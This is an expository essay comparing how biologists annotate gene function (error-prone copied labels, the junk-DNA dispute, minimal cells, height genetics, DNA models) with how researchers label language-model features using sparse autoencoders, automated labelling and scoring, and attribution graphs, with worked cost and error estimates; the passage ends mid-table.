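After finding a gene, biologists still need to know what its protein does. One way to label the gene is to read the published experiments on it. *The Rat Genome Database Curators* (2009) reports that this took an average of 106 minutes per gene for a sample of 20 genes related to diabetes. At that rate, reading about every human protein-coding gene would take about 17 person-years. But sequencing has produced far more protein sequences than anyone can study. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) report in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* that people had reviewed only 0.3% of the nearly 185 million entries in one protein database.

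Software labels most of the other proteins by finding a close match in the database and copying its label. This often works, because proteins with a common ancestor tend to do similar things. It fails when related proteins have evolved to do different things, and the mistake can then spread. Suppose laboratories have tested protein A, and software copies its label to B, then from B to C, and so on. If each copy has a 10% chance of introducing a mistake, and mistakes never cancel out, the label has only a 59% chance of being right after five copies (0.9 to the power of 5). A user who sees the label on the last protein may not know that only A was tested.

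Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often such labels are wrong. They chose 37 families of enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) whose functions were known in detail from laboratory experiments, and examined 7,255 database entries labelled as members of these families. They checked whether each sequence matched the known patterns of its labelled family and had the amino acids needed for the reaction.

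In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the broader group of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, which curators check by hand, the rate was close to zero for most families. About 85% of the errors in one large database were labels more specific than the evidence justified, such as the name of an exact reaction when the sequence showed only the general type of enzyme. Error rates are probably lower for proteins in general, because the sample came from groups in which similar enzymes carry out different reactions.

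The errors also accumulated. Almost none of the relevant sequences submitted to that database in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the errors, only three had been corrected and one label had been removed.

Rembeza and Engqvist tested the labels of one class of enzymes in the laboratory. The class had 1,058 sequences, of which researchers had previously characterised only 17. They tried to produce 122 of the proteins in bacteria, obtained 65 in usable form and tested whether these carried out the expected reaction. From the results and the structure of the remaining sequences, they concluded that at least 78% of the class had the wrong label. Some inactive proteins may have folded badly, but others carried out different reactions. One class is not enough to estimate the error rate for all enzymes. In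 a broader computer analysis, nearly 18% of sequences had no resemblance to any tested member of their class.

### The genes that few people study

Copied labels can be only as informative as the original experiments, which have concentrated on a small share of genes. *Hidden in plain sight*, a 2019 review, cites an estimate by Edwards and colleagues that 70% of research on human proteins still focused on the 10% known before the genome was sequenced. *Functional unknomics* found in 2023 that many human proteins still had no known function, including some that have changed little over long periods of evolution and so probably matter.

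Experiments that measure all genes at once regularly point to neglected ones, so a shortage of data isn't the only reason for the neglect. The 2024 study *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that researchers tend to drop these genes between finishing such an experiment and writing it up, in favour of genes that others have already studied.

Some of the preference may be reasonable. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, from June 2026, reports that heavily studied genes tend to be older, active in more tissues and less tolerant of mutations. Such genes are easier to study, and some are probably more important. But it is hard to separate a gene's importance from the attention it has received, because a gene that many people have studied also has more recorded functions and connections, which make it look more important. Fear of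 being ignored is a weaker reason to avoid neglected genes, since the 2024 study found that papers on them may attract more citations.

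## What the annotated genome has and has not explained

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, biologists had linked fewer than 100 genes to inherited diseases. OMIM, a catalogue of genetic disorders, now lists about 5,000 such genes. Biologists have had great success using the sequence and its annotation to explain diseases that a single broken gene can cause. Common diseases and ordinary traits such as height have been much harder to explain, and biologists still disagree about whether most of the genome does anything useful.

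### Finding a broken gene

Geneticists placed the gene for Huntington's disease on chromosome 4 in 1983, then needed another ten years to find it. A reference genome and a list of genes make such searches much shorter. In 2010 Sarah Ng and colleagues sequenced the exons of four people from three families with Miller syndrome, a rare disorder that affects the face and limbs. After they discarded variants that also appeared in public databases or in eight other people's exons, only one gene, DHODH, still had two variants in every patient, enough to disable both copies.

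This filter is powerful because coincidences are so unlikely. Suppose each patient has 20 genes with two rare variants, out of 19,000. The expected number of genes that three unrelated patients share by accident is

19,000 × (20 ÷ 19,000)³ ≈ 1 in 45,000

Coincidences are more common in practice, because long genes collect more variants. Still, researchers can use the method without a theory of the disease. DHODH encodes an enzyme that helps cells make the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and a fault in that enzyme isn't an obvious cause of malformed limbs. Doctors can use the discovery to predict who will have the syndrome, but it doesn't show how the faulty enzyme changes a growing face.

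Sequencing still leaves many patients without a diagnosis. In 2023 Caroline Wright and colleagues reported on about 13,450 people in Britain and Ireland, mostly children, with severe developmental disorders that doctors had been unable to diagnose. Sequencing led to a diagnosis for about 41% of them. Some of the others may have variants outside the protein-coding genes, where harmful variants are much harder to tell from harmless ones.

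*Massively parallel identification of functionally consequential noncoding genetic variants* describes one way to look for harmful non-coding variants. The researchers took 3,059 rare ones from undiagnosed patients. For each, they made four versions of a 100-letter piece of DNA centred on the variant, one for every possible letter at that position, and tested which changes altered the piece's ability to control a gene. *Computational and experimental strategies for functional validation of non-coding variants in pancreatic cancer*, a review, reports that only a small fraction of non-coding variants have a detectable effect in such tests. The rest may still have effects in the genome, because a 100-letter piece may behave differently away from its normal surroundings.

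Genetics also helps drug companies choose targets. In 2003 researchers found that some French families with very high cholesterol had overactive versions of a gene called PCSK9. Others then found people with disabled copies, who had low cholesterol and less heart disease and seemed otherwise healthy. This suggested that blocking the gene's protein could prevent heart disease safely, and drugs that block it reached the market in 2015. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drug programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as those without it. Since only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, most genetically supported programmes probably still fail.

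### The dispute over the other 98%

Less than 2% of the human genome codes for proteins. *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) mapped activity across the whole genome, including which stretches cells copy into RNA, where gene-controlling proteins attach, and how cells package the DNA. It assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome, counting any stretch that showed at least one of these activities in at least one of the cell types tested.

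Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, replied that natural selection seems to preserve less than 10% of the genome. If 80% of the genome were functional, at least 70% of it would have functions that selection doesn't maintain. Mutations should gradually destroy such functions, so it's hard to see how they could last.

Part of the argument is about the word "function". A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) distinguish what a part does from the effect for which selection kept it. They note that roughly half the genome consists of elements that spread by copying themselves and the remains of such elements. These elements can be biochemically active because activity helps them spread, even if it does nothing for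 the person carrying them.

Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended the consortium in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argued that estimates of conservation are circular, because they use old copied elements as a baseline and assume that these have no function, and that sequences which regulate genes can change much more than protein-coding sequences and still work. These are fair objections to treating 10% as a firm upper limit, but they don't show that activity is evidence of function.

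Graur later approached the question through the harm that mutations do. A child has about 70 mutations that neither parent had. Suppose 5% of those that land in functional DNA are harmful (a guess):

| Share of genome that is functional | New harmful mutations per child | Children with none | Births needed for two such children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 6% | 33 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 70% | 3 |

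Human families have never averaged 33 children. The University of Houston's *Work by UH Scientist Suggests at Least 75 Percent of the Genome is Junk DNA* (2017) reports Graur's estimate that 10% to 15% of the genome is functional, and at most 25%. The 25% limit depends on how often mutations do harm and on how selection removes them. A population can tolerate more harmful mutations if selection mostly removes people who carry many of them.

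The consortium later narrowed its wording. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) defines a functional element as one that specifies a molecular product or has a biochemical activity with a "mechanistic" role in regulating genes or the genome. Its list of candidate regulatory elements covers 7.9% of the human genome. That figure is much closer to what the critics expected, but it isn't a revision of the 80%, because it leaves out many transcribed regions.

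### How active is random DNA?

In 2013 the biologist Sean Eddy proposed putting a long stretch of random DNA into human cells and repeating ENCODE's measurements on it as a control. If random DNA were just as active, activity alone would be no evidence of function.

Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, came close to this. They reversed about 101,000 letters of human DNA around the gene HPRT1 and inserted the result into yeast and into mouse stem cells. Reversal destroys the genes and control signals but keeps the overall mix of letters and the repeats.

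In yeast, transcription (copying into RNA) began at about three times as many places in the reversed DNA as in an average stretch of the yeast's own genome. The researchers put an essential gene next to eight start sites, four in the reversed DNA and four in the normal human version, and all eight produced enough of the gene's product for the yeast to survive. Gvozdenov (2023) also found that yeast begins transcription at many places in random DNA.

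In mouse cells, however, the reversed DNA was silent, possibly because reversal had nearly quadrupled the number of C–G pairs, which can attract chemical marks that silence DNA. Camellato and colleagues tested this by making a version without these pairs, and it stayed silent even though the marks were largely gone.

This suggests that mammalian cells don't transcribe just anything. But 100,000 letters is a small sample, since some stretches of the normal human genome that long are quiet too. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, scrambled the whole genome on a computer instead. They used Puffin-D, a neural network trained on human data, to predict where transcription would start:

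| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2,258,412 |
| Reversed | 522,771 |
| Shuffled locally, keeping the frequencies of letter pairs | 444,570 |
| Shuffled across the genome, keeping the frequencies of letter pairs | 17,272 |
| Single letters shuffled across the genome | 101 |

So "random DNA" doesn't provide a single baseline. The predicted number of start sites ranges from almost none to nearly a quarter of the normal number, depending on how much local structure the scrambling preserves. Even the highest prediction leaves most start sites unexplained by background noise. Adey and colleagues suggest that selection may have favoured the rest, or that common kinds of mutation may create start sites by accident. In the second case, a genome could be much more active than random DNA without the extra activity being useful.

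The other weakness is the model, which Adey and colleagues could check against only two long reversed sequences from laboratory experiments, both versions of the HPRT1 region. It correctly predicted no activity in either, but that is little evidence of how well it predicts the amount of activity in scrambled DNA that isn't silent.

The same group has since studied living human cells that contain about 40% of the genome of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant. The human cells start transcribing the plant DNA at places mostly unrelated to the plant's genes, so this DNA is a rough substitute for random DNA. Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) relays an early result from New Scientist, that the plant's non-coding DNA had about 80% as many start sites per 1,000 letters as human non-coding DNA. The blog post describes this as strong evidence that almost all the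 activity ENCODE detected was noise.

Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) summarize their results more cautiously in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*. They report that transcription is sparser in the plant DNA, especially for RNA with the tail that cells add to most finished messages, and conclude that human transcription is a mixture of noise and function. The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the computer predictions, and it isn't clear whether the model or the choice of plant DNA is responsible for the mismatch. Either way, calling a transcript functional requires further evidence.

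### A cell with 473 genes

The human genome may be too big and cluttered to be a fair test. A better test is a bacterium whose genome biologists stripped down and then built from scratch. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it in 2016. They started with a synthetic genome of 901 genes and disabled genes at random to see which ones the cell could lose. They then built smaller genomes and put them into cells of a related species. The final version, JCVI-syn3.0, has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA. It divides about every three hours, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

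The researchers had the complete sequence of this genome and knew from experiments that the cell needed nearly every gene. Yet *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that 149 of the genes, about 31%, had no specific known function in 2016. For 79 of these, researchers could not suggest even a broad category of function.

"Minimal" needs some qualification. Which genes the cell needs depends on the rich broth it lives in, and the designers kept a few dispensable genes to make construction easier. Later experiments showed that the cell could also do without some genes that had seemed necessary. Together, these qualifications account for at most a small part of the 149 genes.

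Progress since then has been steady but incomplete. The institute (JCVI) reports that 92 of the 493 genes in syn3A, a healthier strain with some genes added back, have unknown functions. Mushegian and colleagues use a stricter definition of "unknown" and start from 56 proteins whose database labels gave no information. They compared the proteins' sequences with known families, and their shapes, as predicted by the AI program AlphaFold, with known structures. They were able to make predictions about 16 of the 56, which nobody has yet tested in the laboratory.

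Some of the new labels make the cell more puzzling. One necessary gene, MMSYN1_0281, resembles a bacterial toxin gene, but its protein lacks all four of the amino acids that make the toxin work. Several other necessary genes resemble parts of bacterial immune systems, although the cell grows in a broth that contains nothing to defend against. Some of these proteins may not matter at all. Disabling a gene can also stop a neighbouring gene from working, and the cell may die for that reason, so even this direct test can mislead researchers about what a gene does. Earlier experiments found signs of such disruption at or near four of the puzzling genes, but not at MMSYN1_0281.

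In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulate syn3A's whole life cycle of about 100 minutes in space and time, including its metabolism, the copying of its chromosome, and its division. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* gives the average timetable from 50 simulated cells. Chromosome copying finishes at about 50 minutes, the cell has doubled in volume by 65, and it finishes dividing at 105. The model also reproduces measurements of how long RNA molecules last and how many ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) the cell contains.

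These matches are weaker evidence than successful predictions about new experiments would be, because imaging data constrain how the simulated cell grows, and the University of Illinois, where much of the work took place, says the team repeatedly refined the simulation against experiments. A harder test would be to delete each gene in turn. The model can't include a protein function that nobody knows, so deleting one of the unexplained necessary genes should kill the real cell but probably leave the simulated one unharmed.

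### Twelve thousand variants for height

Some genes in the minimal cell remain unexplained. Height, by contrast, is difficult to explain because so many genes contribute to it that even a correct explanation might be too long to be useful.

To find variants that affect a trait, geneticists run association studies. They measure a trait such as height in many people, read their DNA at places where people commonly differ, and test at each place whether people with one letter are taller on average than people with another. Since this amounts to about a million independent tests, they accept only results that would occur by chance less than once in 20 million tests.

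In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. Together these account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, so each accounts for about 0.0033% on average. For a variant with frequency p that adds b centimetres per copy,

share of variation = 2p(1 − p)b² ÷ variance of height

If half of all copies carry the taller letter and the standard deviation of height is 6.5 centimetres, a share of 0.0033% means an effect of only half a millimetre per copy. The number of people needed for an even chance of detecting such a variant is roughly

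30 ÷ 0.000033 ≈ 900,000

This is why small studies found few variants and larger ones keep finding more.

The effects are so small for at least two reasons. Variants with large effects are often harmful, so selection keeps them rare. Height also depends on many processes, from bone growth to hormones and nutrition, and any gene that slightly alters one of them can alter height. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard went further and proposed an "omnigenic" model, in which genes influence one another so extensively that almost any gene active in the relevant cells affects a trait a little, mostly through a smaller set of core genes.

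If they are right, a short explanation might still be possible, but only of the core genes. The variants that Yengo and colleagues found offer some support for this, because they cluster near genes already known to cause disorders of skeletal growth. A fairly short account of how bones grow could therefore be true and useful to doctors. But it wouldn't explain why one healthy person is three centimetres taller than another, because that difference is the sum of thousands of tiny effects.

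Adding up the variants' effects does predict height, but less well for people of other ancestries, among whom the same variants account for only about 10% to 20% of the variation. Many of the variants are just neighbours of the DNA letters that affect height. People tend to inherit the two together, but these patterns of inheritance differ between populations. An account of what actually causes differences in height should hold up better across populations.

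### Prediction without mechanism

Most variants that association studies find lie outside protein-coding sequence, where they presumably affect how much of a protein cells make and when. Two large neural networks now predict such effects directly from DNA.

AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes in a million letters of DNA at a time. It was trained to predict laboratory measurements such as how active each gene is, where transcription starts, and how accessible the DNA is (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). Researchers can estimate a variant's effect by running the model on the sequence with and without the variant and comparing the outputs. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary of the paper, the model predicts 5,930 kinds of signal for human DNA and equalled or beat the best earlier models on 25 of 26 tests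 of variant effects. These tests don't measure how often a doctor could rely on it for a single patient.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from DNA alone. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9 trillion letters from species across the tree of life. Evolution tends to remove damaging changes, so a variant that greatly lowers the probability the model gives a sequence is more likely to be harmful. In the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the model's developers report over 90% accuracy at telling harmless from potentially harmful variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. BRCA1 is unusually well studied, so it is a good gene for checking the model, but it may not be typical of other genes.

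AlphaGenome meets only half of the standard of explanation applied to the other maps. It predicts the effects of changing a letter of DNA, often better than any theory biologists have written down. But its output is a set of numbers that doesn't show which proteins attach where or why the gene responds.

This may not matter to a doctor who only needs to rank a patient's variants, but it matters more when someone asks about a situation unlike the training data. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026), the genome biologist Wendy Bickmore expects AlphaGenome to be useful but notes that data are missing for many human cell types and for how they change as the body develops. Every cell in an embryo has nearly the same DNA, so the sequence alone can't determine which genes are on in a particular cell.

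Biologists are also far from an alternative theory. Human genes respond to enhancers, stretches of DNA where several control proteins must often gather before a gene switches on. An enhancer can be millions of letters from its gene, with other genes in between. The human genome has hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions, and Bickmore calls it "embarrassing" that nobody knows where they all are or which genes they control.

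The models can help to build such a theory, because researchers can test them far faster than they can test cells. A researcher can change every letter of an enhancer in turn, see which changes alter the prediction, and test the most interesting ones in the laboratory. Researchers can also look inside the models. In their 2025 preprint on Evo 2, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features, including ones for the boundaries between exons and introns, places where control proteins attach, and structural elements of proteins. Nobody had given the model labels for any of these. The researchers could recognise them because biologists had already annotated the same things in the genome, and a feature for something biologists haven't yet discovered would be much harder to identify.

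## Labelling the features of language models by machine

Unlike the genome, a language model has no existing annotation, so anyone mapping one has to find and name its internal features without known answers to compare against. Machines now do most of the finding and naming, and people check only a small share of the results.

Knowing a model's exact wiring isn't enough to understand the model. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the abilities of language models still surprise researchers who know both the calculation the models perform and their training objective.

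### Sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, a fixed list of numbers of the same length.

The encoder, the first half of the autoencoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary and sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, describe training dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models. In its basic form, the quantity to minimise is

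squared error of the reconstruction + λ × number of active features

The number λ sets the penalty for each extra feature. The first term prevents the autoencoder from activating nothing, and the second prevents it from describing every token with thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

Suppose a toy model represents each token with only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: "French" is (1, 0), "law" is (0, 1) and "French law" is (0.6, 0.8). A token in a French contract has the activation (3.1, 3.9). Here are three ways to describe it:

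| Active features | Reconstruction | Squared error | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 24.82 | 24.82 | 24.82 |
| "French law" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| "French" at 3.1, "law" at 3.9 | (3.1, 3.9) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A higher penalty favours the single feature, and a lower one favours the pair. The language model's internal values are the same in both cases, so whether the autoencoder learns one feature or two depends partly on the penalty chosen by whoever trains it.

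Training also has to find the directions, by adjusting the encoder and decoder slightly after each batch of activations. No amount of training removes all ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if French and law always occurred together in the text, no method that only reconstructs activations could reliably separate them without further assumptions. In toy experiments, autoencoders have also merged independent features, because training penalizes one combined feature less than two separate ones. McDougall and colleagues list whether this happens in real models as an open problem.

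Anthropic's 2024 dictionary of 34 million features covers a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in that layer's activity. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The label correctly predicted the effect of an intervention, but only for one feature that the researchers had picked out of millions.

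McDougall and colleagues covered whole models instead of one layer. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 256,000 features at three points in every layer of five models, and some of a million features at four layers of each. The largest model has 62 layers, so one set of its 256,000-feature dictionaries contains

62 × 3 × 256,000 ≈ 48 million features

Many of these are probably near-copies, because the same feature can persist through several layers.

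### Writing a label and scoring it

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to label the neurons of another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2, together with the neuron's activity, and wrote a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only that description to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activity, so perfect guesses would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

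For an invented neuron that responds to the idea of returning, the scoring might look like this:

| | went | back | to | the | shop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Guess from the label "returning to a place" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Guess from the label "verbs of movement" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the labels, or 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more.

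Paulo and colleagues made the process cheap enough for dictionaries with millions of features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through each model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and had it write a label.

The choice of passages affects the label. If the labelling model is given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, its label is often precise but leaves out the weaker cases. If it is given an even spread of strengths, the label can become too broad to mean much. Some features have few or no passages to choose from. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never activated in the sample, and another 15% did so no more than 200 times. This is a problem for anyone looking for signs of rare and dangerous behaviour,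 because the features for such behaviour may be among these.

Guessing a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues also scored labels with yes-or-no questions. In "detection", a language model reads the label and some passages and picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Detection is the less strict test. For example, the label "verbs of movement" could pass on the passage in the table, because "went back to the shop" contains a verb of movement.

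High scores on such tests can still go with very loose labels. Test sets contain plenty of activating passages, but in ordinary text a typical dictionary feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a label lets the scorer recognise 95% of the passages that activate a feature and reject 95% of those that don't. Out of a million ordinary passages, 100 activate the feature, and the scorer picks out

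0.95 × 100 = 95 correctly

0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,000 wrongly

Only about one in 500 of the chosen passages would activate the feature, so the label is much broader than the feature. The autoencoder shows directly when a feature is active, without the label, but someone who had only the label would be badly wrong about what the feature responds to.

Labels based on input text also fit some features poorly. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, though the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. They therefore added a test in which experimenters strengthen a feature and a scorer judges whether the label matches the change in the model's writing. A label that passes this test is more useful to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

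In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that labels in ordinary English can also be vague and inconsistent, and that people sometimes have to rewrite them. They used labels written in a small structured language instead. These were as accurate as the English labels but shorter and more consistent, and they let researchers compare the complexity of features across a model's layers.

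McDougall and colleagues scored Gemma Scope 2 with a yes-or-no test, without human raters. Features that were active less often scored somewhat better. Wider dictionaries and a larger number of active features improved reconstruction but had little effect on the scores. McDougall and colleagues caution that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### What it would cost to check the labels

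Writing the labels is very cheap. At Paulo and colleagues' price of $200 per million features, labels for Anthropic's 34 million would cost about $6,800, not counting the scoring. If a person then checked each label once, at 79 seconds per check (the average time for one edit in FlyWire), the work would take

34 million × 79 seconds ≈ 746,000 hours ≈ 373 person-years

Checking this dictionary would cost $37 million if a person-year costs $100,000, which is a guess. That is more than 5,000 times the cost of the labels. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering neural networks. The check would take all of them two to four years.

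Each check could take more or less than 79 seconds. Reading the same 40 passages as the labelling model, perhaps 960 words, would take about four minutes, which would raise the total to roughly 1,100 person-years. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated when Anthropic's researchers ran 10 million tokens through the model. Skipping those would reduce the total to 130 person-years at 79 seconds each.

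Checking a random sample would take far less time, as in connectomics. A person could check 10,000 labels in about 220 hours and estimate the share of bad ones to within about half a percentage point. But if 5% of the labels were bad, about 1.7 million bad ones would still go undetected. The checker can also judge only whether a label fits the passages, and even a perfect fit doesn't show that the dictionary is complete or that the model uses the feature.

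### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary so far reproduces a model's activity exactly. Researchers can measure what is lost by replacing the model's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it and testing how well the model still predicts text. With the GPT-4 dictionary, the model did only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Missing features are harder to identify. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in a dictionary of 34 million features. McDougall and colleagues say that narrower dictionaries completely miss some features that wider ones contain, and that nobody has a good measure of how many are missing or how much this matters. A biologist can count the synapses that haven't been assigned to any neuron on the map. Researchers can measure how much of a model's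 activity a dictionary fails to capture, but that activity isn't divided into units they could count.

Some of the structure may be missing because a model can spread one feature over several layers, and a dictionary that covers a single layer shows only part of such a feature. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries that cover several layers at once, but these take far more computation to train.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

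If an autoencoder finds the features that a model uses, training it twice should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

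They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and decoder comparisons both matched the same two features, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each (identical directions score 1). Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for a dictionary of 131,000 features from the larger Llama 3 8B.

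Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865, well above the average of 0.72.

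One possible reason is that each dictionary is a partial sample of a longer list of real features. If so, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would contain more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Longer training increased the overlap, and frequently active features were more likely to be shared, so some of the mismatch may come from rare features that the autoencoder had too little data to learn well. An older autoencoder design was also more stable. Earlier studies of such autoencoders, with smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, had found more than 90% of features in common. But extra data may not be enough to solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary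 can work well even if its features aren't reproducible.

Shared starting numbers can also mislead researchers who compare dictionaries. A 2024 study by Balagansky and colleagues matched features from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection used for that study had started from the same random numbers, so part of the agreement between layers may be an artefact. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues released some dictionaries in several versions with different starting numbers, so others can test for this effect.

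### Good labels from random networks

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They labelled and scored the features automatically and got results similar to those for the trained models. Méloux and colleagues treat this as one of interpretability's "dead salmon" results.

Features of a network with random weights can still receive correct labels, because text has structure before any network processes it and random calculations preserve some of that structure. For example, the token "Paris" enters the network as its own list of numbers and usually remains distinguishable from other tokens a few layers later. An autoencoder can find a direction for it, and a language model can then correctly label the feature "the word Paris". The correct label is not evidence that the network has learned anything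 about Paris.

This shows that a high score on activating text isn't enough to validate a feature, just as biochemical activity isn't enough to show that a stretch of DNA has a function. Dictionaries of trained models may still be useful, but interventions are better evidence than these scores. Strengthening a "Paris" feature in a random network would change the output, but there is no reason to expect sensible sentences about France.

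Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing every explanation with a stated alternative and reporting the explanation's uncertainty. A network with random weights is one suitable alternative. They also note that the original salmon result came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The same mistake is easy to make with a large dictionary. If someone searched 34 million features for signs of deception, using a test that an unrelated feature passes one time in 1,000, about 34,000 unrelated features would pass. Geneticists avoid this mistake by setting a much stricter threshold when they test a million places in the genome.

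### Tracing one answer at a time

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method that traces this for a single prompt with "attribution graphs". The method relies on transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. Both use only a few active features at a time, but an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder reproduces what a layer's neurons do to their input. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to several later layers.

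Transcoders make the connections between features simple to calculate, provided that researchers hold fixed the model's attention, the part that moves information between tokens. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. Software calculates these effects for all the features active on the prompt, then removes the features and connections that contribute little to the model's next token. The remaining features and connections form the graph.

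In Anthropic's best-known example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the worm's touch circuit, the graph correctly predicted the effect of a deliberate change.

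The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. If "a few" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each success takes about 12 hours. Explaining 1,000 prompts would then take six person-years. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another, which for some prompts is the interesting part.

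Computing requirements also limit the method. With a straightforward design, the computing needed to train a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this growth with more efficient software, but still trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. In their graph comparisons, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence on the answer.

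### Agents that test their own labels

The first labelling systems wrote one description of each feature and did not revise it. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system in which an agent proposes several competing descriptions of a feature, writes prompts to test them, and revises them based on the results. The agent also looks for new features by writing sets of prompts and searching for features that separate one set from another. On Gemma 2 models, its descriptions were better than single-attempt labels, and it kept a record of its tests that people can audit.

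Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B directly, without a dictionary. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch a neuron off and substitute activity guessed from its description | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
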